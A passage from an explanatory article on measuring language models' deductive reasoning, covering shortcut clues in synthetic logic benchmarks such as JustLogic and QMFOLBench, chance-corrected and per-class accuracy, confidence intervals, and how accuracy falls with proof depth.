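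The True and False scores are the most useful of the recomputed figures because those items require a proof or disproof, but shortcuts can still raise them. A model that finds the query's statement in the paragraph can rule out Uncertain and guess between True and False, and the negation clue makes that guess correct about 72% of the time. Only GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 score higher than that on these items.

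### Shuffling premises and swapping paragraphs

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B on all 1,050 test items with the premises in each item shuffled, which doesn't affect the label. GPT-4o-mini gained 2.8 points and Llama3-8B lost 3.3, so the order of the premises seems to matter little.

In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues paired each query with the paragraph from a different item. The new paragraph contains no information about the query, so the correct answer becomes Uncertain. They still scored the responses against the original labels, to see whether a model could recover them. A perfect reasoner would always answer Uncertain and so match the original label on 35.0% of items, the share that were Uncertain to begin with. The reference point is therefore 35.0% rather than the 33.3% expected from guessing.

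GPT-4o-mini answered Uncertain to every item and scored 34.95%. Llama3-8B scored 36.95%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues consider Llama3-8B's result more informative because GPT-4o-mini overuses Uncertain anyway.

This is good evidence that neither model used the templates, because the templates are part of the query and the swap leaves them in place. A model that followed the template rule would still have scored 66.4%. But the experiment can't detect use of the overlap clue. After the swap, the query's statement is missing from the paragraph, so a model that only checks for it would also answer Uncertain every time. Shuffling the premises can't detect it either, because the overlap stays the same. A direct test would need Uncertain items whose queries appear in the paragraph.

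### Clues that come from logic itself

JustLogic's clues are side effects of its design, and a better generator could avoid them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that other clues come from deduction itself. They used propositional problems made of facts and if-then rules, where the answer is either provable or not provable, and generated them in two ways. Rule-priority draws facts and rules at random and then works out which statements they prove. Label-priority first decides which statements are true and then draws facts and rules that agree with those decisions.

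They trained BERT, an early transformer, on each kind of data and tested it on both:

| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

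Both methods can produce every problem in the chosen range, and the laws of logic don't change between them. A model that had learned to deduce should therefore pass both tests. BERT has the capacity to do so, since Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that it solved every problem correctly. Training on a mixture of both kinds of data didn't fix the failure. Accuracy at depth 6 was 95.6% on the mixture but 55.2% on a slightly altered version of the label-priority data.

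Their explanation starts with monotonicity, which means that adding a premise can never undo a proof. If the facts stay the same, adding rules can therefore only increase the number of provable statements or leave it unchanged, so a problem with many rules is more likely to have a provable query. In the rule-priority data, 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules were provable, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A model can get most of the large problems right by counting sentences and predicting that the query is provable when there are many.

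Zhang and colleagues removed this clue by discarding provable problems with many rules until both answers were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. On this balanced test, the model trained on the original data scored 88.3% at depth 6, down from 95.5%, so it had been using the number of rules to predict the answer. A model trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% at depth 6 on the label-priority test, compared with 57.3% for the model trained on the original data. That is still far from mastery, and other clues remained, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules.

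Removing several clues at once requires generating many more problems. If a share p of the problems in a group have the more common answer, balancing the group keeps only a fraction 2(1 − p) of them, so the generator has to produce 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many. Among rule-priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are provable, which requires about 5.5 times as many problems. Restricting the group to a narrow range of average rule lengths raises the provable share to 97.5% and the requirement to 20 times as many. Fixing the number of rules at 58 as well raises the share to 99.1% and the requirement to almost 56 times as many. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such clues together is infeasible.

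The word "inherent" needs a qualification, because monotonicity concerns the effect of adding a premise to a particular problem. Whether longer problems are provable more often across a dataset depends on how the designer selects them. JustLogic's program builds the paragraph before it picks the query, so the number of premises should not help predict the label.

Editing problems can also be less wasteful than discarding them. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* makes a provable problem unprovable by removing facts or rules, then adds others to keep its size and depth similar. To make an unprovable problem provable, it adds one rule that completes a proof and deletes another rule with the same conclusion. The original and edited problems are nearly identical but have opposite answers. The table shows the correlation of three features with the answer, where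 0 means no linear relationship.

| Feature | Original data | Edited data | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Times the query's statement appears | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Average size of the rules | 0.082 | −0.131 | −0.021 |

The combined correlations are close to zero partly because the correlations in the edited problems run in the opposite direction from those in the originals. A model that could tell edited problems from original ones could still use the correlation within each half to predict the answer. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* acknowledges that more complex combinations of features may remain exploitable.

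### Models that never trained on the generator

BERT learned from hundreds of thousands of labeled problems that large ones were usually provable, so the results of Zhang and colleagues show that a high score is weak evidence of deduction if the model was trained on problems from the same generator. But a general-purpose model tested on JustLogic has at most a few worked examples in its prompt, which gives it little chance to learn that untemplated queries tend to be Uncertain. The results therefore don't show that such a model relies on statistical clues.

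A model can use some clues without special training because they match habits it may already have. One such habit is answering Uncertain when a statement never appears in the premises, which is usually correct in JustLogic.

A model can also go wrong by looking for the query's words in the premises. Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022), in *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, trained a program to edit RuleTaker problems so that a model would get them wrong, and used a logic solver to recompute the correct answer after each edit. The model they attacked had 99.3% accuracy on the ordinary test, but it got 28.6% of the edited problems wrong. It often failed when the query's statement, such as "Dave is big", appeared among a rule's conditions, as in "If Fiona is round and Dave is big then Erin is big". Gaskell and colleagues think shortcuts played only a minor part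 in its overall performance, since otherwise it would have failed more often.

Distinguishing trained from untrained models requires knowing what a model trained on, which is hard to determine when the generator is public, as JustLogic's is.

### Repairing a test

Chen and colleagues note that drawing Uncertain queries from the paragraph would remove the overlap clue but not the template clue, so a repair has to address several things together:

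1. Set equal numbers of True, False and Uncertain items at each depth, using a stated definition of depth for the Uncertain ones.
2. Take every query from a statement that appears in the paragraph, and use truth tables to confirm that the Uncertain ones are undecided.
3. Draw the wording of all queries from the same templates with the same frequencies, and negate half of the queries under each label.
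4. Build groups of items that differ in as little as possible except the answer.
5. Test simple rules and trained classifiers on the query alone, the paragraph alone, and the relation between them, at each depth. If any of them clearly beats a constant answer, find the cause and generate the items again.

The fourth step is the hardest. Take the premises "The alarm rings" and "If the alarm rings, the dog barks", and the query "The baby wakes". A third premise determines the answer:

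| Third premise | Answer |
|---|---|
| If the dog barks, the baby wakes. | True |
| If the dog barks, the baby does not wake. | False |
| If the baby wakes, the dog barks. | Uncertain |

All three items have the same query and the same number of premises, and the query's statement appears in each. But only the False item contains "not". Asking "The baby does not wake" about the same paragraphs swaps True and False, so "not" in the premises no longer indicates False. However, "not" still rules out Uncertain unless the designer adds an Uncertain item with a premise such as "If the baby does not wake, the dog barks".

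Even then, the statement about the baby appears in the "if" part of a conditional only when the answer is Uncertain. Removing this clue requires True and False items that use modus tollens, in which the dog does not bark and the reader has to reason from the "then" part back to the "if" part. Each correction makes the item depend more on the inference, but the designer has to notice each clue before correcting it.

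A repaired test would also have harder Uncertain items, so its scores would not be comparable with JustLogic's published scores. The models would need to be run again. Rescoring their old responses wouldn't be enough, because the original test has only about 20 Uncertain items that the overlap rule gets wrong. A model trained on items from a repaired generator may still learn a pattern that none of the designer's checks covered. The most direct way to find out is to test the model on items from a differently built generator, as Zhang and colleagues did.

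## Reading accuracy against chance at each depth

When a test has equal numbers of True, False and Uncertain items, a model can score one third without any reasoning. GPT-4o-mini scored 51.8% on JustLogic, about 18 points above that. A model could get this score by solving some items and guessing on the rest, or by answering Uncertain whenever it doesn't find a proof. To tell these apart, a reader needs the accuracy for each answer class and how often the model gave each wrong answer. The number of items at each depth also matters, because a guesser can easily score well above one third on a small sample.

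### Scores that need no reasoning

Uniform guessing means picking each of the three answers with equal probability. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, prove that its expected score doesn't depend on the mix of labels. Each guess has a one-in-three chance of being correct, whatever the right answer is.

A model that always gives the same answer scores that answer's share of the items, so its score depends on the mix of classes. Always answering Uncertain scores 35.0% on JustLogic's test set. If the three classes are equal in size, a constant answer scores one third, and so does any other way of answering that ignores the items. For example, a model that randomly answers True 10% of the time, False 20% and Uncertain 70% will get 10% of the True items, 20% of the False items and 70% of the Uncertain items right, which averages to one third.

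Small subsets are rarely split evenly among the three answers. OpenAI's o1 was tested on only 70 JustLogic items, and its accuracies by class imply that 27 of them are True, 22 False and 21 Uncertain. Always answering True would score 38.6% on those items. A score at one depth should therefore be compared with the score from always giving the most common answer at that depth, as well as with one third.

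To express a score as a distance from guessing, suppose a model solves a share k of the items and guesses uniformly on the others. Its accuracy a is then

a = k + (1 − k)/3 = 1/3 + (2/3)k

and solving for k gives the corrected score:

k = (a − 1/3) / (2/3)

The chance-corrected score is 0 for accuracy at chance and 1 for perfect accuracy. GPT-5.5's 88.8% on JustLogic becomes 0.83, and GPT-4o-mini's 51.8% becomes 0.28. The correction removes only the benefit of blind guessing, so the shortcut rule that scores 79.6% on JustLogic without any inference still has a corrected score of 0.69.

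### Two failures with the same score

Now suppose that a model proves or disproves a share k of the True and False items, and answers Uncertain to everything else. It gets every Uncertain item right without effort. With equal classes, two thirds of the items are True or False, so its accuracy is

a = (2/3)k + 1/3

The formula for overall accuracy is the same for a model that guesses and one that defaults to Uncertain, so overall accuracy can't separate them. If k falls to zero as proofs get longer, both scores fall to one third. A curve that levels off at 33% may therefore come from a model that answers Uncertain every time.

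The two failures predict very different results within each class. For GPT-4o-mini, k is about 0.28:

| | True items correct | False items correct | Uncertain items correct | True and False items called Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing predicts | 51.8% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 24% |
| Defaulting predicts | 28% | 28% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 32.7% | 94.3% | 53% |

The first three figures in the last row come from Chen and colleagues. The fourth follows from another of their figures, that GPT-4o-mini answered Uncertain to 67.7% of all items. (The predictions treat the classes as equal, which is nearly true.)

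Defaulting to Uncertain explains GPT-4o-mini's answers far better than guessing does, but it doesn't explain all of them. A model that only defaulted would never call a True item False. GPT-4o-mini gave the opposite answer, or no usable one, on about 18% of the True and False items. When it answered True or False on these items, it was right about 62% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. So it has a strong habit of answering Uncertain, and it infers poorly when it chooses True or False.

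Llama3-8B's overall score of 57.8% is only six points from the other model's, but the two models fail in different ways. Its score gives a k of 0.37, so defaulting to Uncertain predicts 37% on True and False items and 100% on Uncertain ones, while guessing predicts 57.8% in every class. Llama3-8B scored 58.1% on True items, 46.6% on False and 67.8% on Uncertain, much closer to the guessing prediction. It also answered Uncertain to 35.0% of the items, the same as the share whose correct answer is Uncertain.

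Balanced accuracy is the average of the three class accuracies. A constant answer scores one third on it, however uneven the classes are. In the earlier example of a test whose share of Uncertain items drifts from 20% to 50%, always answering Uncertain would have a balanced accuracy of 33.3% at every depth. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing the models that grade other models' outputs, because plain accuracy is sensitive to the mix of classes. They show that with two classes it is a linear transformation of Youden's J, which is the sum of the two class accuracies minus 1. J equals balanced accuracy corrected for chance, and the formula for k makes the same correction with three classes.

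But balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish guessing from defaulting to one answer either, because it averages the accuracies for each answer and so hides the differences between them. GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy is 50.8%, about the same as its plain accuracy.

### Accuracy by class in JustLogic

A confusion matrix shows the full pattern of answers, with a row for each correct answer and a column for each answer given. Chen and colleagues don't print one, but a reader can work out much of it for the six models they ran on all 1,050 items. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their figures and cover only the True and False items.

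| Model | k | True correct | False correct | Uncertain correct | Called Uncertain | Opposite or unusable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.83 | 86.9% | 83.2% | 95.6% | 15% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 76.5% | 74.9% | 93.7% | 19% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 56.7% | 45.1% | 92.9% | 35% | 14% |
| Llama3-70B | 0.47 | 54.9% | 40.1% | 96.2% | 35% | 17% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.37 | 58.1% | 46.6% | 67.8% | 17% | 30% |
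| GPT-4o-mini | 0.28 | 25.3% | 32.7% | 94.3% | 53% | 18% |

GPT-5.5 made 102 errors on the True and False items, and in about 100 of them it answered Uncertain rather than the opposite of what the premises prove. Its remaining weakness on this test is that it fails to find some proofs, or finds them but still answers Uncertain. The overall accuracy of 88.8% doesn't show this.

The models differ little in accuracy on Uncertain items. Five of the six score between 92.9% and 96.2%, and Llama3-70B is ahead of GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues write that the weaker a model is, the more its accuracy on Uncertain items exceeds its accuracy on the other two classes. That holds at the extremes, where the gap is 10.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 65.3 for GPT-4o-mini. But Llama3-8B, the second-weakest model, has a gap of only about 15 points. The gap depends on how often a model defaults to Uncertain, and some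 weak models more often give an incorrect True or False answer instead.

Most models also do better on True items than on False ones, by nearly 15 points for Llama3-70B. Combining True and False items into a single figure would hide this difference, which is much larger in QMFOLBench.

### Why Unknown is harder in QMFOLBench

Zheng and colleagues do print a confusion matrix for QMFOLBench, which has 960 items in each class. For GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode switched off, it is:

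| Correct answer | Answered True | Answered False | Answered Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 77.1% | 0.2% | 22.7% |
| False | 0.4% | 11.9% | 87.7% |
| Unknown | 7.6% | 0.4% | 92.0% |

This model rarely recognizes a disproof, and it labeled 87.7% of the False items Unknown. Simple defaulting doesn't explain this, because the model's overall accuracy gives a k of 0.40, which would predict about 40% accuracy on both True and False items. Misuse of the label False doesn't explain it either, since the model is right about 95% of the time when it answers False.

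The other seven models show the same tendency less strongly:

| Model | True correct | False correct | Unknown correct | False called Unknown | Unknown called True or False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.4% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.1% | 86.4% | 92.1% | 13.0% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 99.1% | 90.3% | 83.2% | 4.5% | 16.7% |
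| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 67.5% | 74.6% | 30.0% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.5% | 68.5% | 76.6% | 25.4% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.9% | 52.3% | 67.2% | 27.1% | 32.8% |

Every model tested on JustLogic does best on Uncertain items. On QMFOLBench, only GPT-5.4 without reasoning does best on Unknown, and the other seven models do best on True. The difference comes mainly from how the two benchmarks build their undecided queries. JustLogic's queries are usually missing from the paragraph, while QMFOLBench's reuse the predicates in the premises, so a careless step can lead to True or False.

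Accuracy depends on a model's bias toward particular answers as well as on the items. GPT-5.4 without reasoning defaults to Unknown so often that it scores higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode on Unknown items, although DeepSeek scores much higher on False items.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that False items are difficult because models reason forward from the premises. This leads straight to the query on a True item, but on a False item the model has to notice that its conclusions contradict the query. If it doesn't, it tends to answer Unknown. In one item, the query is that some animal builds nests, has webbed feet and has no stripes. The premises together imply that no animal with webbed feet and no stripes builds nests, so the answer is False. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort found no premise that ruled out such an animal, and answered Unknown. It answered correctly on a version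 of the same item with five added distractors, so it could sometimes find the disproof.

The choice of measure affects which class looks hardest. False has the lowest accuracy for six of the eight models, but Unknown has the lowest F1 score, which Zheng and colleagues also report, for six of the eight. F1 for Unknown goes down whenever a model calls a False item Unknown, so it counts errors on False items as well as Unknown ones. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort gets 99.0% of Unknown items and 93.9% of False items right, but its F1 is slightly lower for Unknown (96.4) than for False (96.7). The confusion matrix keeps these errors separate because each row covers only items with the same correct answer.

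### Can models solve the items they call Unknown?

A model that wrongly answers Unknown may have failed to find the proof, or it may have had an answer and not given it. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, call both cases "epistemic" Unknowns, as opposed to genuine ones, where the premises don't settle the query. They gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the logical formulas from 204 FOLIO items, asked for a label with no written reasoning, and told both models not to use Unknown to express doubt about their own reasoning. GPT-5.2 still labeled 41.5% of the True and False items Unknown, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled 72.6% that way. Huang and colleagues warn that results from such a strict prompt don't show the best either model can do.

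They then asked about each query and its negation, with follow-up questions if the answers were Unknown or contradicted each other. This reduced the wrong Unknowns to 36.3% and 53.3%, so the model could reach an answer in some of the cases where it had originally said Unknown. But the number of undecided items that Claude called True or False rose from 13 to 21. In early trials, simply discouraging Unknown in the prompt didn't reliably reduce those answers and sometimes caused the same kind of error.

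Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that offering Unknown as an option makes models deny that they can answer, "even when they can". They ran three models twice on 1,000 True and False items, half from FLD and half from FOLIO, once with only True and False as options and once with Unknown added. Adding Unknown lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time.

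Chance alone would produce most of that drop. A model that has no proof can guess between two options and be right half the time, but with a third option it can answer Unknown, which is always wrong on these items. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 78.4% on the FLD items with two options and 53.0% with three, when it answered Unknown on 42.4% of them. If it had guessed at random between the other two options on those 42.4%, it would have scored 74.2%, so the loss of correct guesses accounts for about 21 of the 25 points. Across all three models and both datasets, it accounts for about 17 of the 19.8 points.

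The models do sometimes answer Unknown on items they could solve, but this tendency is much smaller than 19.8 points suggests. When Ling and colleagues removed the Unknown option and reran the items that the models had called Unknown, the models got about 66% right, where guessing would get 50%. Corrected for guessing, the models could solve roughly a third of these items. A program that classified the models' written reasoning found that 40.6% of it had reached the correct label before the model answered Unknown, although the program was often wrong.

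Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. One model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. This is consistent with a model choosing whichever option isn't True or False when it hasn't reached an answer. The share of wrong "Unknown" answers also rose with the number of proof steps, much as models on PROLONG drift toward "unprovable". A benchmark therefore needs to report that share at each depth, not just for the whole test.

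### How far chance can reach at one depth

A model that guesses on all 150 JustLogic test items at one proof size will get 50 right on average. The standard deviation of its score is √((1/3 × 2/3)/150), or 3.8 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% range of about 7.5 points either side of 33.3%. A score between about 26% and 41% at one proof size is therefore consistent with guessing. Each answer class has only about 50 items at each proof size, which widens the range to 13 points either way.

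That range applies to guessing, so a researcher also needs a confidence interval around the model's observed score. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out the usual method, which relies on the fact that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve (the central limit theorem). The interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed accuracy and n is the number of items.

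Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this fails on small tests. If a model gets all 20 items right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if there were no doubt about its accuracy. With other high scores, the interval can extend above 100%. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

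(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95%. Compared with the usual interval, it moves the center toward 50% and doesn't shrink to nothing at the extremes. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two for an accuracy of 88% on 30 items of one class. The usual interval runs from 76.3% to 99.6%, and Wilson's from 71.9% to 95.5%. The difference matters most for Uncertain items, where models often score above 90% and there are few items at each depth.

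*CogniLoad* (2025), another synthetic reasoning benchmark, plots 90% Wilson intervals (z = 1.645) at each level of difficulty. These are narrower than 95% intervals on the same data. Chen and colleagues give 95% Wilson intervals for JustLogic, but only for overall scores.

The reported accuracy at proof sizes 6 and 7 was 40% for o1, compared with 84% for GPT-5.5. However, o1 was tested on only 20 items at these sizes and got eight right. The Wilson interval for its score runs from about 22% to 61%, which includes the one-third accuracy expected from guessing. Someone guessing would get eight or more right about 34% of the time, so the score alone doesn't show that o1 did better than chance at these sizes.

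o1 answered Uncertain to nine of its ten items at size 7. A uniform guesser would answer Uncertain to nine or more of the ten less than once in 2,000 attempts. So o1 was almost certainly defaulting to Uncertain rather than guessing uniformly, and its low score is little evidence of how it would do if it committed to True or False.

All these intervals assume that the items are independent. This is reasonable for JustLogic, which generates each argument separately. QMFOLBench has 180 items for each combination of depth and width, but the same logical structures recur across four subjects and five levels of distractors. With three labels and three random seeds, there may be only about nine basic structures in each combination. If one is unusually hard, a model may fail on it repeatedly, so the real uncertainty is larger than it would be with 180 independent items. Bowyer and colleagues found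 that the usual correction for groups of related items also gives intervals that are too narrow when there is little data. Only a Bayesian model of the groups reached the intended coverage.

### Many depths and many prompts

If a model guesses at all seven proof sizes, each score has a 5% chance of falling outside the 95% range. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. If ten models all guessed at seven sizes, three or four of the 70 scores would fall outside the range. A single high point in the middle of a flat curve is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle proofs of that size.

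The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of depths. For seven depths of 150 items, that widens the range expected from guessing to about 10.4 points either way, so a score has to exceed roughly 44% to count as above chance. Holm's method, which Chen and colleagues use to compare models, is a little less strict. It uses the p-value at each depth, which is the probability that a guesser would do at least as well. It compares the smallest of the seven p-values with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Without such a correction, "the deepest level at which the model beats chance" is a poor summary because it favors depths where the model scored well by luck.

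Trying several prompts and reporting the best has a similar effect. Yauney and Mimno propose comparing the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers. If F(x) is the probability that one guesser gets at most x items right, then the probability that the best of t guessers gets at least c right is

1 − F(c − 1)ᵗ

On the 20 items at o1's largest sizes, a single guesser gets eight or more right 34% of the time, but the best of six guessers does so 92% of the time. The best of six would average about 38% accuracy on 150 items and about 35% on all 1,050. JustLogic's overall scores are far above that, so the choice of prompt can't explain them. At a single depth, though, the choice of prompt could make a guesser look slightly better than chance.

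Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 prompts for each of six small models on 16 tasks. The best prompt beat ordinary random guessing in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 it did no better than the best of as many random guessers as prompts tried. This second baseline may be too strict because it treats the guessers as independent, while different prompts for the same model often produce the same answers. Using it still requires researchers to report how many prompts they tried.

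### Scores below chance and missing answers

A score well below one third usually means that the model follows a rule that fails on these items, because guessing doesn't score that low on a large sample. For example, a RuleTaker model scored 11% by treating every unstated fact as false. The corrected score is then negative, and researchers shouldn't round it up to zero, because that would hide the sign of a systematic error.

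A score below one third is less surprising within a single class, where accuracy should be compared with how often the model gives that answer overall. GPT-4o-mini's 25.3% on True items is too low for uniform guessing on 344 items, but the model answers True or False only 32.3% of the time. If it gave those answers without regard to the items, it would get about 16% of the True and False items right. It does better than that in both classes.

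Missing answers can also push a score below chance. A response may hit a length limit before it reaches a label, or give the label in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognize. A guesser that fails to give a usable answer 20% of the time is expected to score 26.7%, not 33.3%.

Suppose a model leaves 30 of the 150 items at one depth unanswered and gets 80 of the other 120 right. It scores 53.3% if missing answers count as wrong, but 66.7% if the researcher drops those items. If missing answers count as Uncertain, and Uncertain is the correct answer for ten of the 30, it scores 60%. Dropping the items is the riskiest choice for a graph of accuracy against depth. Long proofs tend to need long responses, so the missing items are probably among the hardest, and the score at large depths would cover only the easier ones.

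The number of unusable responses is sometimes too small to matter. Ling and colleagues dropped only seven of 3,000 response pairs because one response in the pair was unusable. But the scoring program can noticeably change results even when the responses are complete. When Chen and colleagues reran their test without premises using a stricter program, GPT-4's or Llama's result on LogiQA 2.0 moved by 1.8 points. The safest rule is to count missing answers as wrong, never as Uncertain, and to state how many there were at each depth.

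### A template for one depth

A report on one depth should start with the counts, from which a reader can calculate everything else. Here are invented results for a model at proof size 7, with 50 items in each class:

| Correct answer | Answered True | Answered False | Answered Uncertain | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 24 | 3 | 22 | 1 |
| False | 4 | 18 | 26 | 2 |
| Uncertain | 2 | 1 | 47 | 0 |

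The summary below uses 95% Wilson intervals and counts missing answers as wrong.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure of depth | Proof size 7 (total argument forms); Uncertain items take the size of the proof in their paragraph |
| Items | 150, generated independently |
| Uniform guessing | 33.3%, with a 95% range of 25.8% to 40.9% |
| Best constant answer | 33.3% |
| Best shortcut rule at this depth | Its score on the same 150 items |
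| Overall accuracy | 59.3% (51.3% to 66.9%) |
| Corrected score k | 0.39 (0.27 to 0.50) |
| True items correct | 48% (35% to 61%) |
| False items correct | 36% (24% to 50%) |
| Uncertain items correct | 94% (84% to 98%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 59.3% |
| True and False items called Uncertain | 48%; guessing predicts 20%, defaulting 61% |
| Correct when the model answered True or False on those items | 42 of 49 (86%) |
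| Missing answers | 3 of 150 |
| Other tests run | Seven depths, one prompt; Holm's correction for comparisons with chance |

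## Finding out why accuracy falls with depth

A model that makes occasional mistakes will fail more often on long proofs than on short ones, even if the later steps are no harder. Falling accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model has reached a depth limit. Deeper items also tend to contain more text, more conditions to track and a different mix of inferences. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) lists accumulated errors, long context and more information to track as separate reasons for failure, and describes larger logic problems as more tedious, not more difficult. To tell these causes apart, a researcher has to vary one and hold the others fixed.

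### A model of accumulating errors

Suppose each step of a proof succeeds with probability p, whatever happened at the other steps, and a single failed step ruins the proof. A proof with d steps then succeeds with probability p^d. If a failed proof still earns the right label with probability g, the accuracy is

p^d + (1 − p^d)g

With three answers and g = 1/3, this gives:

| Success at each step | Depth 5 | Depth 10 | Depth 20 |
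|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.95 | 85% | 73% | 57% |
| p = 0.99 | 97% | 94% | 88% |

With g = 1/3, this is the formula for correcting a score for chance, where k = p^d. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the chance of completing a task without error falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For s = 50%, that is about 14 steps when p is 0.95, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. Two models with almost equal accuracy on one-step items can therefore differ greatly on long ones.

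*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes the same law in the form exp(−λd), where λ is −ln(p). This form has no term for lucky guesses, so it predicts that accuracy falls to zero as depth increases. Anyone who fits it to a three-answer test should first convert each score to k. If p is constant, a graph of ln(k) against depth is a straight line.

JustLogic provides data for trying this. Chen and colleagues extended their generator to proof sizes 8 to 11 and tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 on the new items. The table gives the models' scores and the value of p that would produce each score if g were 1/3.

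| Proof size | GPT-4o | Implied p | DeepSeek R1 | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 77.3% | 0.81 | 90.0% | 0.92 |
| 4–5 | 63.3% | 0.84 | 83.3% | 0.94 |
| 6–7 | 57.3% | 0.85 | 68.0% | 0.90 |
| 8–11 | 53.0% | 0.88 | 65.0% | 0.92 |

DeepSeek R1's scores are close to what a constant p of about 0.92 would give. Its score drops 25 points between the smallest and largest proofs, but the curve shows no sign that it handles the tenth step worse than the first. GPT-4o's scores fall more slowly than they would with any constant p. Neither model is recent. GPT-5.5, which is newer, scored 84% at sizes 6 and 7, which corresponds to a p of about 0.96.

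### Where the assumptions fail

GPT-4o's accuracy curve probably flattens because some items are easier than others, not because the model gets better at each step as proofs grow. Suppose a model never fails a step on half the items and succeeds at 90% of steps on the rest. It averages 95% per step but completes 56% of 20-step proofs, compared with 36% for a model that succeeds at 95% of steps on every item. Accuracy on the hard items falls at low depths, while the easy items keep the overall curve up. A g above one third would also flatten the curve, and JustLogic's shortcuts make that likely.

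The opposite can happen if steps become less reliable as the work goes on. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge from training. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns, and its accuracy on individual turns also fell.

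That decline could have come from the conversation getting longer or from the models being influenced by their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the history. When they replaced all the earlier answers with correct ones, any remaining decline had to come from length. When they inserted wrong answers instead, accuracy at turn 100 was lower, and it dropped further as the share of errors rose. Very large models had almost no trouble with a long, correct history but still did worse after a faulty one.

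Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be partly because their reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the conversation. The same method would work for deduction. A researcher could give a model the first five conclusions of a ten-step proof, all correct in one version and one wrong in another, and ask for the sixth. The premises would stay the same, so a difference in accuracy would show how much earlier mistakes cause later ones.

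*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) builds a rising error rate into the formula. The chance of an error at step d is ε₀ + γd/L, where ε₀ is the starting rate, γ sets how fast the rate rises, and L is the number of steps over which a model can keep adequate track of its own work. When the rates are small, the chance of finishing without an error is about exp(−ε₀d − γd²/2L), so the accuracy curve bends down more sharply than it would under a constant rate. The paper also reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely. But it estimates ε₀ and γ from the overall curve of accuracy against depth, not from errors measured at each step, and other causes could produce the same bend.

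The value of g can also change with depth. *DecompSR* (2025), a test of spatial reasoning, found that as problems got deeper, ordinary language models tended to guess at random, while reasoning models began to decline to answer. On a three-answer test, a model that answers Uncertain whenever it cannot work out the answer has a g of 0 on True and False items and 1 on Uncertain ones. Fitting the curve only to True and False items is safer, with g estimated from how often the model picks each wrong answer.

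The formula also assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. A model that writes out its reasoning may notice a contradiction and go back to correct it, in which case p reflects only the errors that remain after checking.

### Text length and the PROLONG results

The strongest evidence that input length matters comes from PROLONG, the benchmark in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. It has 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22, each with one provable and one unprovable query, for a total of 2,400 items. Guessing scores 50%. The median input grows from 133 tokens (words or pieces of words) at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22. SWI-Prolog, a conventional solver, takes only half a second on the largest programs.

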